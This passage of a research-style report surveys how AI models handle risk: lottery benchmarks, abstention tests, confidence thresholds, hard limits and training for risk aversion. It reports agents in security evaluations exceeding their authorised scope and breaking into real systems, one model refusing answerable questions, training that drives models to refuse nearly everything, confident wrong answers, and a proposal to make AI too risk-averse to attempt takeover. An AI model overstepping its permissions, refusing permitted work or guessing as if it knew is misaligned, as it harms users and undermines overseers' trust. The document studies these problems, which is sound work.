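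Most of the leading models also switch abruptly, always choosing the gamble over one amount and never over the next, whereas people switch gradually. An abrupt switch is easier to predict, but it also means that a small change in an offer could make thousands of copies of a model change their choice together.

### Higher stakes

In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which the researchers raised from $10 to $10 million. The figures for the four frontier models are approximate:

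| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Value of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

The worst outcome here is half the expected value, so the premium can be at most 50%, and Sonnet 5's was almost half of that. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models' caution did not come from failing to calculate it. Even GPT-5.6 Sol therefore departs from expected value when enough money is involved. A firm that tested a model with $1,000 could misjudge how it would manage a pension fund.

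Llama 4 and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of neutral at every scale, which is hard to reconcile with their answers about bare gambles. Llama 4's scores on those gambles imply a premium of about 16% for a $200 gamble with the same relative spread, and Qwen3-8B took every sure amount on offer when the spread was widest. The stakes prompt stated the expected value and asked for an explanation, which may account for the difference. If so, the wording of the question affects these two models more than the size of the stakes does.

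### When the scenario matters

The researchers also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI system's own resources or standing. Most models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly averse only when managing teachers' pensions, while Opus 5 was strongly averse in six scenarios.

The pension fund can take a fixed annual return for ten years or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 did not always answer the same way. Offered a sure 5%, it took the sure return in one published reply and the gamble in another, and both replies appealed to the same family of utility curves. The cautious reply holds up if the curve applies to the fund's wealth after ten years, since the gamble is then worth only about 3.7% a year. The bold reply assumed twice as much risk aversion but still valued the gamble at 5.9%, which is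 the result for one year's growth. Over ten years it would be 2.8%. One draw settles the whole decade, so the bold reply rested on a mistake. (A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, as the researchers caution.)

Opus 5's largest shift came in a scenario about its own autonomy. One framework lets the AI make a fixed share of decisions without human review, and the other gives it an even chance of making either 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without review. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14 in 100, although the gamble averages 45. Its normalised score was 0.44 lower than for a bare gamble of the same shape, which puts its certainty equivalent close to the worst outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average of 45 was higher.

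Opus 5 may not have been risk-averse here. It replied that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that a framework containing errors was a bad one to work under. A model with no dislike of gambling could give that answer because it sees little benefit in autonomy. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* acknowledges that its method cannot separate a model's attitude to risk from how much the model values having more of a good.

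The same problem affects the risk-neutral models. In another scenario, a region in drought can plant either a crop with a known yield or one that is equally likely to yield 7 tonnes or 1 tonne per hectare. The gamble averages 4 tonnes, so a model that maximises expected tonnes will choose it over a guaranteed 3.9. But going from 4 tonnes to 1 could mean hunger, while going from 4 to 7 might only mean a surplus. A risk-neutral agent can act cautiously when it should, provided it accounts for how good or bad each outcome is rather than treating the number in the prompt as the outcome's whole value.

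### Stable answers and ignored details

The preprint's summary attributes the stability of newer models to their use of expected value. To test stability, the researchers gave four frontier models the token gamble in 37 wordings, including legal jargon and film-noir narration. They also added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday" and changed the order of the options. The scores below show how many tokens the certainty equivalent moved. The scores for wordings and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of results.

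| Model | Repeating the same prompt | Wording | Added sentence | Order of options | Offers shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

These scores measure spread, so a higher score means a less stable answer. One sentence in the preprint reverses this and describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others. The preprint's table shows that Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, and a later section describes the other three as almost perfectly stable. Some of the variation in Opus 5's answers may be reasonable, because a few of the added sentences gave the tokens a use, such as a donation to charity, but the order of the options should make no difference.

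Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Better arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason, although older models did come closer to neutral when the format made the calculation easier. According to two other language models that classified the replies, most older models had also worked out the expected value and seldom got it wrong, but they were more likely to choose against it because of the scenario. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

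Models' caution can also be stable under rewording. In scenarios where a bad result would explicitly close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models stayed cautious, and rewording moved their normalised scores by at most 0.06. In three scenarios where the bad result was just a smaller quantity, rewording moved the scores by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers suggest that an explicit consequence gives a model one clear rule to follow, while a bare quantity requires a new judgement each time about whether to be cautious.

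### Are models moving towards two extremes?

The preprint suggests that leading models may be drifting towards either rigid neutrality or caution so strong that they refuse to answer. There is reasonable evidence of a drift towards neutrality. The scenario changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's attitude in 13 of the 21 situations but Gemini 3.8 Flash's in only one, and the GPT, Sonnet and DeepSeek families show the same trend. But GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 are more cautious about bare gambles than their predecessors, and four frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise.

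The evidence for the second half comes from one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. It refused every question about tokens for itself that had no further consequence, 70% of the questions in the AI scenarios, and 33% in the human ones. Opus 5 was given the same prompts and refused none of 17,750 questions.

In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Swapping the options changes neither the odds nor the payoffs, so an attitude to risk can't explain the difference. A very risk-averse model could also just choose the sure option, which every question offers. The refusals carried a safety-filter code but no reason, and the researchers think the wording triggered them. Opus 5.5's attitude to risk is therefore unknown, and refusals from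 one model with a sensitive filter aren't enough to establish a trend.

A model that refuses too often can still cause harm by freezing. In one of the scenarios that drew many refusals, a data centre has to run one of two cooling protocols, and the model is asked which one to use.

### Two other ways to measure risk attitudes

The lottery tests state the odds, but *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026) had models judge the danger themselves. The study gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money among three investments. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. They then compared how boldly each model acted at the same danger rating, averaging across the whole scale.

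Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. If the orders were random, the chance of five of the six models matching in all three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400, so the agreement is probably not luck. But the sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, which nobody could have predicted from one task alone.

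The study is meant to distinguish a model that misreads danger from one that accepts it, but the danger ratings don't fully allow this. Suppose two models treat the same patient as urgent, but one rates the danger at 40 and the other at 60. The first will look more cautious, though it may only use the scale differently. In the drone task, models rated the danger after the flight, when they could see their own collisions, so a reckless flight could raise the rating. The task's measure of caution is also doubtful, because it counts moves up and down as corrections for wind that pushes the drone left and right.

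The study also reports that the models fall in a narrow band near the middle of the human range. But six models would usually cover less of that range than 100 people, even if the models' attitudes varied just as much.

The two studies partly agree. Claude Sonnet was the most cautious of the five consistent models in July, and its successor had the highest premium in the November stakes test. GPT-5.2 was the boldest of the five in July, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the closest to neutral of the four frontier models in the stakes test. The studies disagree on whether a model has a general attitude to risk. The July study treats this attitude as a stable property that carries over from one domain to another. The Rethink Priorities researchers stopped looking for one underlying attitude and instead described each model's behaviour across their set of situations. The reversal between GLM-5.2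 and Opus 5 supports this second approach, as does Grok 4's behaviour.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a third approach, which treats a propensity such as risk aversion as a position on a scale from −3 to +3. Each question has a labelled range of positions from which a model should answer it correctly. A model at −3 should fail a question labelled −2 to +3, and a model at +3 should fail one labelled −3 to +2. The method therefore counts both too much and too little of a propensity as errors.

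The battery covers 28 propensities with 8,376 questions, but Romero and colleagues have so far tested only whether its labels are consistent, not where any model stands. GPT-4o wrote the questions and labels, and GPT-5.1 then rated the questions without seeing the labels. The ratings matched the labels exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Both models come from OpenAI and could make the same mistakes, and Romero and colleagues note that there is no independent right answer to check against.

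### Questions without an answer

Lottery questions give the model the odds. Tests of abstention come closer to ambiguity, because the model has to recognise that it lacks the information to answer. For example, it can't work out the right dose of a drug for a dog without knowing the dog's weight.

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, tested how well 20 models abstain when a question has an unknown answer, a false premise or missing details. Across 20 sets of questions, larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped, but did not fix the problem.

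Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining. Only three of the models originally tested scored above zero. A risk-neutral model with accurate confidence estimates would answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong, so on average it would not score below zero. Most of the models must have been overconfident or failed to account for the penalty, perhaps because other tests had rewarded guessing.

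Both sets of results predate GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and newer models may abstain better. But a model that handles stated odds well may still not notice when it hasn't been given any. Romero and colleagues describe earlier work in which a separate propensity, the tendency to answer without the necessary information, helped predict results on tests where half the questions couldn't be answered from the text provided.

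A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model abstains well either, because a model that refused everything would get every unanswerable question right. Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of the time on some bare gambles, even though the prompt contained everything it needed. Testers therefore have to count refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

### Do lottery answers predict what agents do?

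*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* does not claim that its lottery results will carry over to agents, and it cites two studies in which models' stated preferences did not correlate strongly with their actions. People are usually more cautious with real money than in hypothetical choices. A language model may also recognise an artificial test and answer differently from how it would act in deployment.

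Even if an agent's attitude to risk were perfectly consistent, much of its behaviour would still depend on its own estimates of the odds. Suppose an agent can gain 1 by skipping a backup, at the risk of losing 10,000. If it puts the chance of loss at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and a risk-neutral agent makes the backup. If it puts the chance at 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is 0.5 and the same agent skips it. The lottery tests also use only even odds, so they provide little evidence about how models handle rare disasters, which often matter most for safety.

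Of these tests, the drone task is the closest to an agent's work, since the model has to act step by step and deal with the consequences of its earlier actions. It is also the task in which Grok 4 went from the most cautious model to the boldest, although the task's flawed measure may partly explain the change.

In 2026 OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in security evaluations had exceeded their authorised scope and broken into real organisations' systems. We cannot infer the agents' attitude to risk from these break-ins, because an agent might have recognised the danger and accepted it, underestimated it, or not registered that the target was off limits. The last explanation is plausible in Anthropic's case because its evaluations were misconfigured.

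A more direct test would put the gamble inside an agent's task. For example, an agent about to delete files could be told that there is a 1% chance of losing work worth 500 points, and that it can spend points on a backup that removes the risk. The expected loss is 5 points, so a risk-neutral agent would spend up to 5 on the backup. An agent that spent 20 would be risk-averse, and one that refused to spend 1 would be risk-seeking or would have ignored the odds. Researchers could also give the same model an equivalent lottery and see whether its answer predicted how many points it would spend on the backup.

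## How designers set the balance

An agent deciding how much to spend on a backup weighs the drawbacks of caution against the chance of a loss. A designer can do a similar calculation in advance and set a threshold for how confident the system must be before it acts instead of falling back.

### When to act

Suppose acting brings a benefit B if the system is right and a loss C if it is wrong, while the fallback brings a loss F either way. If p is the probability of being right, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average and falling back is worth −F. Acting is therefore better when

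p > (C − F) / (B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 90, the system should act only when it is more than 90% confident if falling back carries no loss (F = 0), but more than 50% confidence is enough if F = 40. Each point of F lowers the threshold by one percentage point. If F is above 90, falling back is worse than being wrong, so the system should always act.

Often the designer knows only a range for p, such as 0.6 to 0.95. A cautious system then relies on the bottom of the range and a bold one on the top:

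| Loss from the fallback | Threshold | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (a gain, because a person will probably finish the job) | 0.96 | Falls back | Falls back |
| 0 | 0.90 | Falls back | Acts |
| 40 | 0.50 | Acts | Acts |

The two systems differ only in the middle row, where the range includes the threshold. A designer who can't decide how cautious the system should be may therefore be able to avoid the question by gathering data that narrows the range, or by changing the fallback so that the threshold falls outside it.

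A cautious system should also account for uncertainty about its fallback. If the loss from falling back, F, could be anything from 0 to 40, the worst case is −30 for acting and −40 for falling back, so a maxmin system acts. If its designer had set F to exactly 0, the same system would have fallen back.

### Calibrating confidence

A threshold is useful only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system that reports 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time will pass the 90% threshold and lose 5 points on average whenever it acts. One that reports 85% but is right 95% of the time will miss the threshold and give up an average gain of 5 points whenever it falls back, assuming that falling back loses no points.

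A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the constant using examples that the network did not train on. In a choice between two answers, dividing by 1.7 turns every confidence of 95% into 85%, so it doesn't help find which of those answers are wrong. A system that reports 60% in every case, and is right in 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated but can't separate safe cases from dangerous ones.

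Calibration can also fail when conditions change, because engineers can only check it on the cases they have. For language models, *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model's stated confidence depends more on how committed it is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct.

### Thresholds for different contexts

The same model can use different thresholds for different tasks. A pharmacy assistant might need 99% confidence to state a dose but only 60% to state the opening hours. The threshold can also change within a task, because the loss from falling back depends on the system's situation at the time. A robotaxi can wait at the kerb with almost no loss, but not in a junction. F is the loss that falling back will cause from now on, so it excludes time the car has already lost.

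Some designers state the stakes in the prompt and rely on the language model to work out the threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models this way, with high and low penalties for errors. On difficult science questions with a high penalty, one model scored −3.42 when the prompt left out the stakes and −3.33 when it included them. If refusals score 0, as they usually do in such schemes, the model would have done much better by refusing every question. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond better to stated stakes, but designers don't have to depend on this if they can apply the threshold in ordinary software outside the model.

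### Conformal risk control

A designer can also choose a threshold from past cases, without knowing whether the confidence scores are calibrated. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the average loss below a chosen limit α. The designer collects n cases with known answers and defines a loss that never rises as the threshold rises. For example, the loss could be 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The designer then picks the lowest threshold for which

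(n × average loss + M) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where M is the largest possible loss. Adding M allows for the next case being as bad as possible.

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, the designer picks the lowest threshold at which the system would have acted wrongly at most 9 times, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The chance of a wrong action in the next case is then at most 1%. With fewer than 99 cases, even zero wrong actions wouldn't meet the limit, so the system has to fall back every time.

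The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A record of junctions with working traffic lights is not exchangeable with a junction in a power cut. An agent's own actions can also break the assumption, because they affect which cases the agent meets next.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% is an average over all cases and over all the records the designer might have collected. The chance of a wrong action could be 0.1% in nine-tenths of cases and 9.1% in the rest. The 1% is also a share of all cases, so if the system acts in only 5% of them, a fifth of its actions could be wrong. The method needs a lot of data to limit losses from rare disasters. If the worst possible loss is 10,000 and the limit is an average loss of 10, the designer needs at least 999 cases, even if none of them involved any loss.

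Conformal risk control in this form protects only against wrong actions. A system that always falls back has a loss of 0, so it meets any limit. A designer could also limit missed opportunities, but these become more common as the threshold rises. If the system is poor at telling good cases from bad ones, no threshold will meet both limits.

### Responses between acting and stopping

Many systems don't have to choose between acting fully and stopping. They may be able to gather information, take a step that they can undo, or defer to a person. In the table, the costs are invented and the last column assumes that the system's plan is right with a probability of 0.8:

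| Response | If the plan is right | If the plan is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act fully | +10 | −90 | −10 |
| Take a reversible step | +5 | −30 | −2 |
| Defer to a person | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Fall back | −20 | −20 | −20 |

If the system could only act fully or fall back, it should act when the probability is above 0.70. With all four responses, it should act fully only above 0.92, take the reversible step between 0.63 and 0.92, and defer below that. It should fall back only if nobody is available and the probability is below 0.29. Adding the two intermediate responses therefore makes the system less likely to take the dangerous action and less likely to fall back, without changing its attitude to uncertainty.

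A system should gather information before acting if the information could change its decision and gathering it reduces the payoff by a small enough amount. For example, a plan might have a 0.8 probability of being right, and a check that reduces the payoff by 3 might show for certain whether it is. Running the check raises the average payoff to +3.4, because the system can then act fully on a good plan and defer a bad one.

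A reversible step is valuable only if someone can undo it in time. A mail program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. Actions on the road are harder to undo. In the Cruise case, pulling over looked like a modest step, but it injured the woman under the car.

### Hard limits on irreversible acts

As the possible loss grows, the threshold approaches 100%. With B = 10, C = 10,000 and a fallback that loses nothing, it is 99.9%. Testers would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that a system meets that threshold. Few designers have that much evidence for actions like deleting a company's only copy of its records.

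A hard limit forbids such an action, or requires a person's approval for it, however confident the system is. It works best when it is enforced outside the model, for example by withholding a permission from the agent or capping what it can spend. The system then can't exceed the limit even if it misjudges how likely or how bad an outcome would be.

The limit also blocks the act when it would be right. If the act is right 999 times in 1,000, blocking it all 1,000 times forgoes 9,990 points of benefit to prevent a loss of 10,000, which is barely worthwhile. If it is right only 990 times in 1,000, blocking it forgoes 9,900 points and prevents a loss of 100,000. Designers also have to watch for permitted steps that together amount to a forbidden act, such as overwriting files one by one instead of deleting them.

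Hard limits suit cases where the system can leave things as they are. When doing nothing also has an irreversible outcome, as with an untreated infection or an approaching missile, banning the act amounts to choosing that outcome. The designer then needs to compare the two losses rather than rely on a limit alone.

### What tests teach a model

Language models learn a threshold for answering from the way developers score them, even if nobody chooses one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests teach models to guess. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only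 if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a falsehood.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

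p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This is the earlier threshold rule with B = 1 and F = 0.

A confidence target can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under ordinary scoring, the second model wins by 64 points to 60. With a target of 75%, each error loses 3 points, so its 36 errors reduce its score to −44, while the first model still scores 60.

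*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. These tests check whether a model changes how often it abstains when the stakes change. They also let one model be best at every target, whereas with a hidden penalty the best model depends on which penalty the testers picked. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately hides the penalty from the products it tests, which look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a target of 80%. Because the penalty is hidden, the test measures how cautious the products are as sold.

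OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But a model that abstained from every question would never hallucinate. The proposed scoring, based on confidence targets, deducts points for errors but not for abstaining, so this model would score 0 and rank ahead of any model with a negative score. When failing to answer does harm, a test should deduct points for that too. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Deducting 4 points for abstaining lowers that threshold to 50%. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious.

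### Does penalising errors work in training?

A penalty can reward good judgement in a test, but Che and colleagues show that training a model with that penalty can teach it to refuse almost everything, including questions it can answer.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of the easier half of its questions and 20% of the harder half. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% confident. Answering everything earns an average of −1.48 points per question, while answering only the easier half earns +0.23. Because answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less willing to answer. If the same internal signal controls its willingness to answer easy and hard questions, it stops answering both. Training appears to be working because the average score rises towards 0 as this happens.

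The model then gets stuck, because training affects its willingness to answer in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that it answers. This factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back towards answering shrinks by the same factor.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 questions that the model could reliably answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the harder questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but largely recovered after more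 than 6,000 further steps, in a single run.

Some training methods also change the penalty without the designer noticing. One popular method samples a group of responses to each question and rescales their scores by how much they vary. If one response in a group of 16 is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's rescaled score is +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty was. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the designer intended a threshold of 82%.

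Other researchers have had more success with rewards for abstaining:

- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.
- *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions push the model towards abstaining and stop its accuracy from improving.
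- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for refusing that falls when they refuse too often and rises when they refuse too rarely. Its basic reward for refusing is 1 minus the agent's estimated chance of being right, so before that correction the threshold is 50% whatever the stakes.

These results are compatible with the collapse, which happens only if answering every question loses points on average. With a small penalty or easier questions, it doesn't. But answering everything may often lose points on harder material, since most of the models that Artificial Analysis originally tested on AA-Omniscience scored below zero even with a penalty of 1.

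Che and colleagues recommend that developers make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then apply the threshold only when people use the model. The score for a confidence report c is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. The model also needs a separate reward for being right. Otherwise, a model with a 30% chance on a hard question would average 0.79 for honestly reporting 30% confidence, but could get 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence.

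With this method, the small Qwen model answered about 80% of the questions it should answer, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% and 94% on the same measures. The method also lets designers change the threshold for a new context without retraining. However, all the tests used short factual questions and one family of models. The researchers also read the model's confidence from its internal state, so it is unclear whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

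### Training an attitude to risk

A threshold does not change the model's own attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill propose changing it by making AI systems too risk-averse to gamble on taking over. This is hard to train because nobody can safely let an AI practise with world-changing stakes. Trainers may also have to offer real prizes, because a capable AI might recognise fake ones, and they can afford only small prizes.

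Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned with small prizes carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it with prizes many orders of magnitude larger than the world economy:

| Training method | Safe option chosen at the highest stakes |
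|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Showing pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Showing worked answers | 70% |
| Showing worked answers, some with options tied for best | 70% |

The effect also appeared in other models and partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. But even the best models took the risky option about a third of the time, according to *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. An AI with an independent 70% chance of choosing safely each time would make ten safe choices in a row in only about 3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training is not yet a reliable failsafe.

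A model can also learn the format of the training questions instead of the attitude to risk. When Dhoot and colleagues replaced the fixed options with a budget to divide freely, models trained on worked answers or answer pairs often followed their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble. Training on a written description of the model's character avoided some of these failures. Descriptions of what the model is like, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations, while adding worked examples usually had no effect or worsened the results. The amount of training mattered most. The two Gemma models barely changed until about two million tokens of training, then changed sharply, so a short trial could wrongly suggest that the method does not work.

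Caution can also be a side effect of training for other goals. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and prompts did not remove the effect. The researchers warn that this could discourage worthwhile risks. Such training is probably not the only influence, because *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* found that OpenAI's full-size models became more neutral between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. A developer who changes a model's safety training should therefore measure its attitude to risk again, even if the training did not involve gambles.

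### Testing for both errors

Two systems with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Compared with the right choice, a needless fallback costs B + F, because the system loses the benefit and pays for the fallback. A wrong action costs C − F. Suppose each of two systems makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, with B = 10 and C = 90 as before. System X makes 90 needless fallbacks and 10 wrong actions, and system Y makes 10 needless fallbacks and 90 wrong actions:

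| Loss from the fallback | Cost of a needless fallback | Cost of a wrong action | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 70 | 80 | 20 | 7,400 | 2,600 |

Systems X and Y are both 90% accurate, but X is better when stopping is safe and Y is better when it isn't. Testers should therefore count the two kinds of error separately. They should also repeat the same cases while varying how much harm a delay would cause, to see whether a system acts at lower confidence when waiting is more harmful.

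An action can be wrong without being reckless. A system that acts at 95% confidence when the threshold is 90% has chosen well, but it will be wrong one time in twenty. To tell bad luck from recklessness, testers need cases with known odds, or enough cases to compare the system's success rate with the threshold.

Needless fallbacks are harder to count because nobody sees what would have happened if the system had acted. Che and colleagues' method of forcing an answer shows what a model would have said to a question, and a simulator can show what a vehicle would have done. Dhoot and colleagues tested for excessive caution with separate questions, in which the model should turn down a small, almost certain gain for a better gamble. A model that had only learned to pick the safest option would fail these questions.

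The test cases should include situations unlike anything in training. Testers can hold back a whole category from training, such as every flooded road, because a few random examples would be too similar to the rest. They can also change the format as well as the content. Some of the new cases should be harmless, like a car in an unusual colour, because otherwise a system that stops at anything new will get a perfect score.

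Tests of a system that defers to people have to include those people. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and defers 4% of them, and each deferred decision takes a reviewer three minutes, the reviews take 20 hours a day, which three people can just about manage. If an unusual event raises the share to 40%, the reviews take 200 hours. Testers should simulate the worst day they can plausibly expect, with many similar cases arriving at once, and plant known errors among the deferred decisions. If reviewers start to approve the planted errors as the queue grows, the system no longer has the safeguard its designers relied on when they set the threshold.

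A growing queue also makes deferring more harmful, so under the formula the system should act at lower confidence. But queues tend to grow when conditions are unusual, which is also when the system's confidence is least reliable. Testers need to check what the system does in those conditions, and whether it can take a reversible step, such as parking at the kerb, before there is no one left to ask.
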